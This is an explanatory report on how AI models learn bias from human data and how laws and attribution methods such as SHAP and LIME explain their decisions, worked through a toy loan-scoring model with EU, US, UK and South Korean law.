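# Explaining AI systems to regulators and exposing biases learned from human data

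## How human bias gets into a model, and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to tell people why an AI system produced a given result. Algorithmic bias is the tendency of such a system to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Regulators deal with both. Banks use trained models to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank job candidates, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to investigate. These models learn from records of what people have decided, written and rated. If the records contain prejudice, a model trained on them can learn it and apply it to far more people than any one loan officer or recruiter deals with.

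A regulator who wants to know whether a model has learned human biases needs some account of how it reaches its results, and so does an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. Such accounts are hard to give for the most capable models. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that complexity makes biases more likely to go undetected. They also cite an industry survey in which explainability was the AI topic that financial firms raised most often with their supervisors.

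### What a trained model is

A trained model is a formula whose numbers, called weights, a computer has fitted to examples. Each example has features and a label. The features are the information that goes into the formula, such as an applicant's income, payment record and address. The label is the answer the formula is trained to give, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The weights start out more or less arbitrary. The computer compares the formula's outputs with the labels and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, without checking whether the labels are accurate or fair. After training, the formula can score people who were not among the examples.

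A loan model small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has three yes/no features: good income (I), no arrears (A) and living in the North district (Z). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the weights are 40, 30 and 20:

score = 40I + 30A + 20Z

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. A good income alone earns 40 points, and a clean payment record plus a North address earns 50, so neither is enough. The model therefore approves only people who have a good income and either a clean payment record or a North address. Commercial credit models may use hundreds of features, and large language models have billions of weights, but their weights also come from fitting examples.

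### Four routes from people to model

Bias enters a model most plainly through the labels. Suppose the bank had no better training target than its archive of loan officers' decisions, and that the officers approved everyone with a good income and a clean record but overlooked arrears only for people with a good income who lived in the North. The toy model reproduces every one of those decisions, so it would score 100% accuracy against the archive while preserving the officers' favouritism. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, describes the real-world counterpart, in which a credit model may raise a lender's total profit and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants because its training data encode redlining, the past practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Using repayment as the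 label instead of the officers' decisions helps only partly, because the bank knows who repaid among the people it lent to but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Bias can also enter when a model is trained to predict a poor proxy for what matters. For example, a hospital may want to find its sickest patients but train a model to predict spending, because that is what its billing system records. Patients who could not afford care or who distrusted doctors spent less than equally sick patients, so the model will rank them as healthier than they are. The error comes from the choice to predict spending, so it will remain even if every billing record is correct and the model fits the data better.

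Language models pick up bias from associations in text. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, so the text itself takes the place of ordinary labels. If the training texts follow "the nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he", the model will give "she" the higher probability. The same process links first names, dialects and districts to occupations, crimes and virtues. These associations are still present when an employer asks the finished model to compare two CVs, even though no one who wrote those texts was deciding on a job application.

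The last route is the ratings that developers use to tune language models after that first stage. In a common procedure, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This process passes the raters' shared preferences on to the language model. If they tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, or standard English to dialect, the tuned model will tend to write that way too, even if the raters' instructions never mentioned confidence or dialect.

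These four routes do not cover every kind of bias. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three categories. Systemic bias is found in datasets, organisations' practices and wider society. Computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples. For example, a lender with few records of recent immigrants may score them badly because it lacks data, though nobody ever judged them unfairly. Human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output and fill in missing information. It can arise after training, as when a caseworker relies too heavily on a score. NIST adds that all three kinds can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, which matters in legal disputes.

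### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, an attribute such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids discrimination. A lender that took ten points off every woman's score would be discriminating directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, when whoever applies it cannot justify it. A minimum height for police recruits is the textbook example, because it excludes more women than men. Under EU and UK law, such a rule is justified only if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

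The American doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim. The complainant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then answers that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to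 adopt.

Deleting sex and ethnicity from the data does not prevent bias, because a model can still infer them from proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and a gap in a CV can be a proxy for motherhood. Researchers call this deletion approach "fairness through unawareness", and Ferrara describes it as naive.

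### The approval gap in the toy model

In the toy model, district is a proxy of this kind. Suppose the applicants fall into two groups of equal size, P and Q. In each group, half the people have a good income and half have no arrears, and income and arrears are independent of each other and of district. The groups differ only in where they live, with 80% of group P in the North compared with 20% of group Q. The model has no feature for group membership, but guessing "P" for every northern applicant and "Q" for everyone else would be right 80% of the time.

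| Good income | No arrears | North | Score | Decision | Share of group P | Share of group Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 90 | approve | 20% | 5% |
| yes | yes | no | 70 | approve | 5% | 20% |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | approve | 20% | 5% |
| no | yes | yes | 50 | refuse | 20% | 5% |
| yes | no | no | 40 | refuse | 5% | 20% |
| no | yes | no | 30 | refuse | 5% | 20% |
| no | no | yes | 20 | refuse | 20% | 5% |
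| no | no | no | 0 | refuse | 5% | 20% |

Adding up the three approved rows gives an approval rate of 45% for group P and 30% for group Q, a ratio of 0.67.

Whether that gap amounts to discrimination depends on which applicants one compares. The bank approves everyone with a good income and no arrears, and no one without a good income. The groups differ only among applicants with a good income and some arrears, where the bank approves 80% of group P and 20% of group Q. An auditor who counts only income and arrears as legitimate grounds for a loan will conclude that the model treats equally qualified people differently. An auditor who also counts the district as legitimate will find no difference, since any two people with the same three answers get the same score. Ferrara has built a statistical test for this kind of question, which removes whatever the observed features explain from both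 the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association. Someone still has to decide which features to include, and that requires a legal and moral judgement about whether a home in the North is a fair reason to lend.

Dropping Z from the formula closes the gap. The bank would then approve 25% of each group if it left the cut-off at 60, or 50% of each if it lowered the cut-off to 40. The gap closes completely only because income and arrears are unrelated to group in this example. If members of group Q also had lower incomes, which a history of discrimination might well cause, part of the gap would remain, and few lenders would agree to ignore income.

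Under the EEOC's guidelines (2024 edition), which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies first adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb comes from employment law and does not bind lenders, but people who audit models in other fields often borrow it. The toy model's ratio is 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold.

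The guidelines treat the threshold as rough. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If the toy bank had approved nine of 20 applicants from one group and six of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67. Chance could easily produce a difference that size in such a small sample, but not with 900 and 600 approvals out of 2,000 each. Ferrara's criticism of audits that compare a single ratio with a fixed threshold starts from this problem. As auditors increasingly look at combinations such as older women of one ethnicity, the samples shrink, and the ratio produces false alarms in small groups while missing real disparities in large ones.

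Equal approval rates can also mislead. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals. The ratio of approval rates is then near 1, even though individual members still gain or lose because of their group. Approval counts can't reveal this, so one has to examine how the model computes its scores.

The four-fifths rule may not last in its present form. In the June 2026 opinion that sets out the three steps, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. The Office treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, and says an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Much of the bias a model learns from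 data involves no intent, so under this reading disparate-impact law would not cover a good deal of it. The EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review reported the plan before any final rule had appeared, and noted that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could continue to apply them.

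### Explaining a model and interpreting it

When a ratio of approval rates shows a gap, an explanation is supposed to show where the gap comes from. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US banking agencies define it as how a system "uses inputs to produce outputs", which an engineer's diagram might satisfy. Under the OECD's definition, the people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how it came about, and a diagram would not be enough for them.

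The BIS paper defines explainability as the extent to which a person can be told why a model gave a certain output, such as a recommendation to accept an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how the model works inside. NIST uses the words the opposite way, with explainability referring to how a system made a decision and interpretability to why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. A bank that promised its supervisor an interpretable model would therefore have to explain the model's inner workings under the BIS definition, but its outputs under NIST's. NIST's wording may change, as the agency is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) after the White House told it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. From here on, this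 report uses the BIS definitions.

Under those definitions, people can explain any model they can interpret, but they can't always interpret a model they can explain. Both are matters of degree. A supervisor assessing a model may well answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the model's use and on who is asking.

Some models are inherently interpretable. In a decision tree, a reader follows a chain of if-then questions to the answer. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the toy loan score is a very simple example. But these models quickly become harder to understand as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once, so nobody could grasp a tree with four hundred branches, even though they could inspect every branch.

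Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of interacting weights, are not interpretable in this way. Language models also usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. For such models, people use post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model produces an output. The best known are SHAP and LIME, which score how much each feature contributed to a result, and counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would have changed the result. Because these explanations come from outside the model, they can be wrong about it. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches what drove the output, and a plausible explanation may not be very faithful.

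Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones.

The toy model shows how both kinds of explanation can fail to reveal bias. Take a southern applicant with a good income and some arrears, who scores 40. The bank could truthfully explain that the arrears were the problem, since without them the score would have been 70. That explanation wouldn't tell the applicant that someone in the North with the same income and arrears got the loan. The global explanation is the formula itself, which is complete and perfectly faithful. It discloses the 20 points for a North address, but not who lives there. To derive the 45% and 30% from the formula, a regulator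 also needs to know how the two groups are spread across the districts, which the model doesn't contain.

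## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

Some laws entitle a refused applicant to an explanation of their own case, while others require companies to document for the authorities how they built and tested the whole system. The difference matters for bias because a gap like the one between the toy bank's 45% and 30% approval rates appears only when someone compares many applicants, and a single applicant rarely has the data to do that.

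The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all use of personal data by companies and public bodies. Its AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score borrowers, screen job candidates and assess welfare claims. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The United States has an older and narrower rule for credit.

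| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | Trigger | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation that controls the data processing | Person affected | Request about a solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Borrower | Request after a credit assessment that involved automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
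| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | Request about a harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Sale or release of a high-risk system | Instructions for interpreting and using the output |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | Provider | Authorities | Sale or release of a high-risk system | Documentation of the data and tests, after a check for bias |
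| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Applicant | Refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons |

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

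For years, legal scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears not in its articles but only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore entitled people to at most a general description of how a system works, not the reasons for its decision in their case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that the "meaningful" information the GDPR requires must help people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since taken a position close to the second view in two cases about credit scores.

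The earlier one is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it had used and how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

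The CJEU held that the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role" even when the bank made the final decision. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank, which would have to, would generally not have the information. If a lender treats the score as one consideration among several, and sometimes lends despite a bad one, Article 22 may not apply to either the lender or the agency.

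The case also shows that a law can forbid discrimination without making anyone disclose it. According to the judgment, a national law that authorises automated decisions must require suitable statistical procedures and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. Applicants might never find out whether a credit agency has met those requirements. The German statute quoted in the judgment goes a little further on address data, a well-known proxy. It bars lenders from using scores calculated only from address data, and if a score uses address data at all, the person must be told beforehand. Under that statute, the toy bank could keep its 20 points for a North address because it also counts income and arrears, but its applicants would know that their address mattered.

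### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU gave its fullest account of what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already done enough, and CK sued again.

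The Vienna court that heard the new case appointed an expert to say what the company should hand over. This included the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, while the operator had refused her based on the assessment it used.

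In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. They can therefore require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people could make little of either. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The organisation must provide this explanation even if the system is complex.

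The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful. If the explanation CK received differed from the assessment that led to her being refused, the company has to explain the difference. But she has no right to the formula itself, so she could hardly test a new explanation herself.

The court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment leaves open which changes the company has to mention. In the toy model, either a clean payment record or a North address would have secured the loan for the southern applicant with a good income and some arrears. A bank that could choose would presumably mention the arrears. The applicant must also learn which data the bank used, so the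 district should appear somewhere in the explanation, but the bank would not have to say how the two groups are spread across the districts.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law as a rule denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

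The same procedure applies to evidence about other applicants. The expert's list of scores would have been the most useful item for finding bias, since someone who also knew the sex or age of the people on it could have compared scores between groups. If the list contained personal data about third parties, as it may well have, the authority or court would see it first, and CK would receive only what they decided to disclose after the balancing. The authority and the court were considering whether the company had explained one person's score accurately, and the judgment does not oblige them to look for patterns across groups.

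An explanation given under the GDPR is most likely to expose bias when it names a suspicious feature. An applicant who learns that her credit score used her sex has an obvious reason to complain, but if it used her postcode, she has to know or guess what the postcode is a proxy for.

### Explanations in consumer credit

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right that is easier to trigger because it covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Borrowers can also give their point of view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. If a lender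 refuses credit after an assessment that relied on automated processing, it must tell the applicant about the processing and their right to ask for a human assessment.

The word "risks" could be read to include the risk of discrimination, though the directive does not say so explicitly. A more practical difficulty is that the directive places the duty on the lender, and a lender that buys scores from an agency may not know how the agency calculated them. The CJEU noted this problem in SCHUFA.

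### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, except critical infrastructure.

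Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that its practical effect may be limited, since it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 mainly adds coverage of cases where a person makes the actual decision after looking at a model's output. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking of job candidates and then picks someone from the middle of the list, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, but a rejected candidate could still invoke Article 86.

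Lawmakers have made it hard to tell when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act begins. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 10, 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. On that reading, people can already demand explanations under Article 86.

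A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It could also cite the transitional rule in Article 111. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed chapter takes effect, the Act applies to providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly after that date. A scoring model launched in November 2027 and never redesigned might therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not redesigned. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a refused borrower has a firmer claim under the GDPR or consumer credit law.

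BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should enable people to recognise a breach of their rights, for example by revealing that a system used biased data or that nobody had properly validated it. BEUC wants official guidelines telling deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse an explanation. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observed that anyone with a right against discrimination "needs to see what factors are used in a decision".

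BEUC is right about what people need, but the wording of Article 86 only partly supports its argument. The "main elements of the decision" would naturally include the factors that counted, but not obviously the quality of the training data or a comparison of approval rates. A deployer that bought its system may not know about either. The provider does not have to give the deployer information until December 2027, so the deployer could have to explain decisions for more than a year before the provider has to help.

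### What developers must check and document

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for learned bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If the toy bank retrained its model on its own approvals, for instance, the model's past preference for North addresses would become part of the new training data. Article 11 and its annex require the provider to describe its data and tests in technical documentation, including the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Authorities can demand this documentation,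 but applicants cannot.

Looking for bias against an ethnic group usually requires knowing who belongs to it, and the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council moved it into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of all AI systems. To use this narrow exception, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, which, read literally, would rule out sending them to an outside auditor.

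Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias but expressly does not oblige them to. A bank that buys a credit model may now collect data on ethnicity to test it, if the strict conditions are met. A bank that would rather not know its equivalent of the 45% and 30% figures can choose not to collect the data. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but only from December 2027.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The group performance figures could expose a bias directly, if the provider has measured them and judges them appropriate to include. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing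 it can interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME, or specifies how faithful an explanation has to be.

Under the Act's amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, if they need it for their work. This access may be more useful against indirect discrimination than any individual explanation, because these bodies can ask for results by group and have staff who know how to use them. Its usefulness still depends on whether the provider ran the right tests.

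### A draft standard for bias

Article 10 does not specify how much bias is too much or which measure to use. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a provider that follows a standard formally recognised under the Act will be presumed to comply with the law. The European standard for managing bias under the Act, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so providers have no finished version to follow. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards institute's page on the project, gives November 2024 as its start and lists an English draft dated November 2026.

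The draft covers bias in data and bias that comes from design choices in the algorithm. The summary on DIN's page says this includes any bias that the provider and deployer did not want, judged by what they specified for the system. By that measure, the toy bank's model has no unwanted bias, because the bank wanted a model that matched its loan officers' decisions and got one with perfect accuracy. The summary also says "in the context of the AI Act", which may bring in the Act's concern with unlawful discrimination, and the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias. Much will depend on whether the final text requires companies to test for disparities that their specifications don't mention.

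Critics of a draft standard may have little time to change it. In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up work on AI standards. If the consultation on a draft ends positively, they can skip the usual formal vote and leave comments to be addressed in the next version. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, raises broader doubts about relying on standards bodies here, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The choice between two measures of bias can decide which group bears a model's errors, and engineers on a technical committee have no special authority to make that choice.

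### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. The Act's implementing rule, Regulation B, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the European argument over what counts as "solely automated" does not arise.

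The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from complying. In 2023 it warned them not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason did not accurately explain their decision. The circulars only give the Bureau's interpretation of the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

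Yet the rule leaves lenders considerable freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of finding them in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the toy model these give different answers. The southern applicant with a good income and some arrears has 40 points for income and none for anything else. The people who passed with exactly 60 points all had a good income, some arrears and a North address. Compared with them, the applicant loses points only on address, so address is the principal reason. The average across all applicants is 20 points for income, 15 for arrears and 10 for address. By that comparison, the applicant falls 15 points short on arrears and 10 on address, so the principal reason is arrears.

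Both answers are honest, but only the first puts the proxy at the top of the letter. Even then, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and a reason given only as "residence" might not make anyone think of ethnicity. The letter also contains no information about other applicants.

A regulator or court could look for the group pattern under the separate rules on indirect discrimination. For credit, the Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove the effects test, its version of disparate impact, from Regulation B. That would narrow lenders' liability without changing what they have to tell applicants. A borrower might learn that their address led to the denial but be unable to use the regulation to challenge its unequal effect without evidence that the lender had used the address as a stand-in for race.

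Banks have also had to justify their models to supervisors. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance telling banks to have each model tested by people other than its developers and documented well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works. The aim was to prevent losses from models that were wrong or misused. A model that predicts repayment accurately can satisfy that aim and still disadvantage a group, so such a review would reveal a bias only if the bank chose to test for one.

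### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally fully automate significant decisions. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take account of SCHUFA and the Austrian phone case, but neither judgment binds them.

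South Korea's data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and recruitment systems. These companies must have a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and for summarizing its training data. Few explanation duties elsewhere cover training data, where much of the bias originates. An applicant who learned that a model had been trained on loan officers' past decisions could ask whether those decisions were biased. But the Korean duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible, so a company can argue that its model is too complex to explain. The CJEU has rejected that excuse in Europe.

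## How feature attribution scores inputs and what it shows about bias

Developers often explain a model's output with feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to that output. In a language model, the features are the words or pieces of words in a text. If a model rates people lower because of their sex or district, that feature would ideally get a large score.

### How SHAP divides up a score

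SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It applies the rule to features, dividing among them the difference between one person's score and the average score.

To explain one applicant's score, SHAP starts from the average score of all applicants. It fixes one feature at the applicant's own value, averages the score over other people's values for the remaining features, and records how much the average changes. It then fixes the next feature as well, and so on, until the average equals the applicant's actual score. Because a feature's effect can depend on which features were fixed before it, SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

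Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write v(J) for the average score after fixing the features in a set J. With d features in total, the SHAP value of feature j is:

φ(j) = sum over J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j added) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that excludes j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. The second bracket is the change that feature j causes when it comes after them.

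In the toy loan model, the southern applicant with a good income and some arrears scores 40. Half of all applicants have a good income, half have no arrears and half live in the North, so the average score is 20 + 15 + 10 = 45. Fixing the applicant's good income raises the average to 65. Fixing the arrears then lowers it to 50, and fixing the southern address lowers it to 40. Each change would be the same size in any order, because the formula adds up points. The SHAP values are therefore +20 for income, −15 for arrears and −10 for the address. They add up to −5, which is the applicant's score of 40 minus the average of 45.

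The order in which inputs are fixed matters once we explain the decision instead of the score. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average is the overall approval rate, 37.5%. Fixing the southern address first lowers that rate by 12.5 percentage points, but fixing it last lowers it by 50, because by then the outcome depends only on the address. Averaged over all orders, the address and the arrears get −29 points each and income gets +21. Arrears counted most against the applicant in the explanation of the score, but the address counts equally in the explanation of the decision. Both explanations use SHAP correctly on the same applicant. Günther and colleagues note that explaining the score is standard practice.

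### From one applicant to two groups

The −10 means that the address counted against the applicant. The applicant cannot learn from it that the bank approves 45% of group P and 30% of group Q. If half of each group lived in the North, the bank would approve 37.5% of each group. This applicant's SHAP values would still be +20, −15 and −10, because they depend only on the averages across all applicants.

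An auditor who knows which group each applicant belongs to can average each input's contribution by group. Every northerner gets +10 for the address and every southerner gets −10. Since 80% of group P live in the North, the address is worth +6 points to them on average, and −6 to group Q. Income and arrears average out to zero in both groups, so the whole 12-point difference in average scores comes from the address, which the approval rates alone could not have shown.

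The same calculation can expose biases that cancel out. If the bank added a feature that gave group Q 12 extra points on average, the two groups' average scores would be equal, but the address's average contributions would still be +6 and −6. But Popoola and Sheppard (2026), who surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because fairness depends on assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone cannot settle.

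### LIME, gradients and deleted words

The computation needed for exact SHAP values grows rapidly with the number of features. Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights of that sum are the explanation. For the toy score, LIME would recover weights close to 40, 30 and 20, since the model is already a weighted sum. For a complicated model, the sum only approximates the model near one input, and the result depends on what the user counts as near.

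Gradient methods need access to the model's internal calculations. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, to the actual input. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, each with its own gradient, so the user has to combine these gradients into one score per word. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel. The L2 norm, which measures their overall size, avoids this but doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the output.

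Two other methods are common for text. Occlusion deletes a word and records how the output changes. Attention scores are weights a language model computes that set how much it draws on each word, though researchers dispute whether these amount to an explanation.

### Features that carry the same information

Proxies cause trouble for attribution because there are two ways to average over the features SHAP has not yet fixed. Günther and colleagues use the version that draws their values from the whole population. Popoola and Sheppard give the version that draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features already fixed.

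The two versions give different scores if the toy data also includes each applicant's group, which the bank's formula ignores. For a southern applicant from group Q, the first version gives −10 to the address and 0 to the group. In the second version, learning that someone belongs to group Q lowers their expected score by 6 points, because most of group Q live in the South. If SHAP fixes the group before the address, the group gets −6 and the address −4. If it fixes the address first, the address gets −10 and the group 0. Averaging the two orders gives −7 for the address and −3 for the group.

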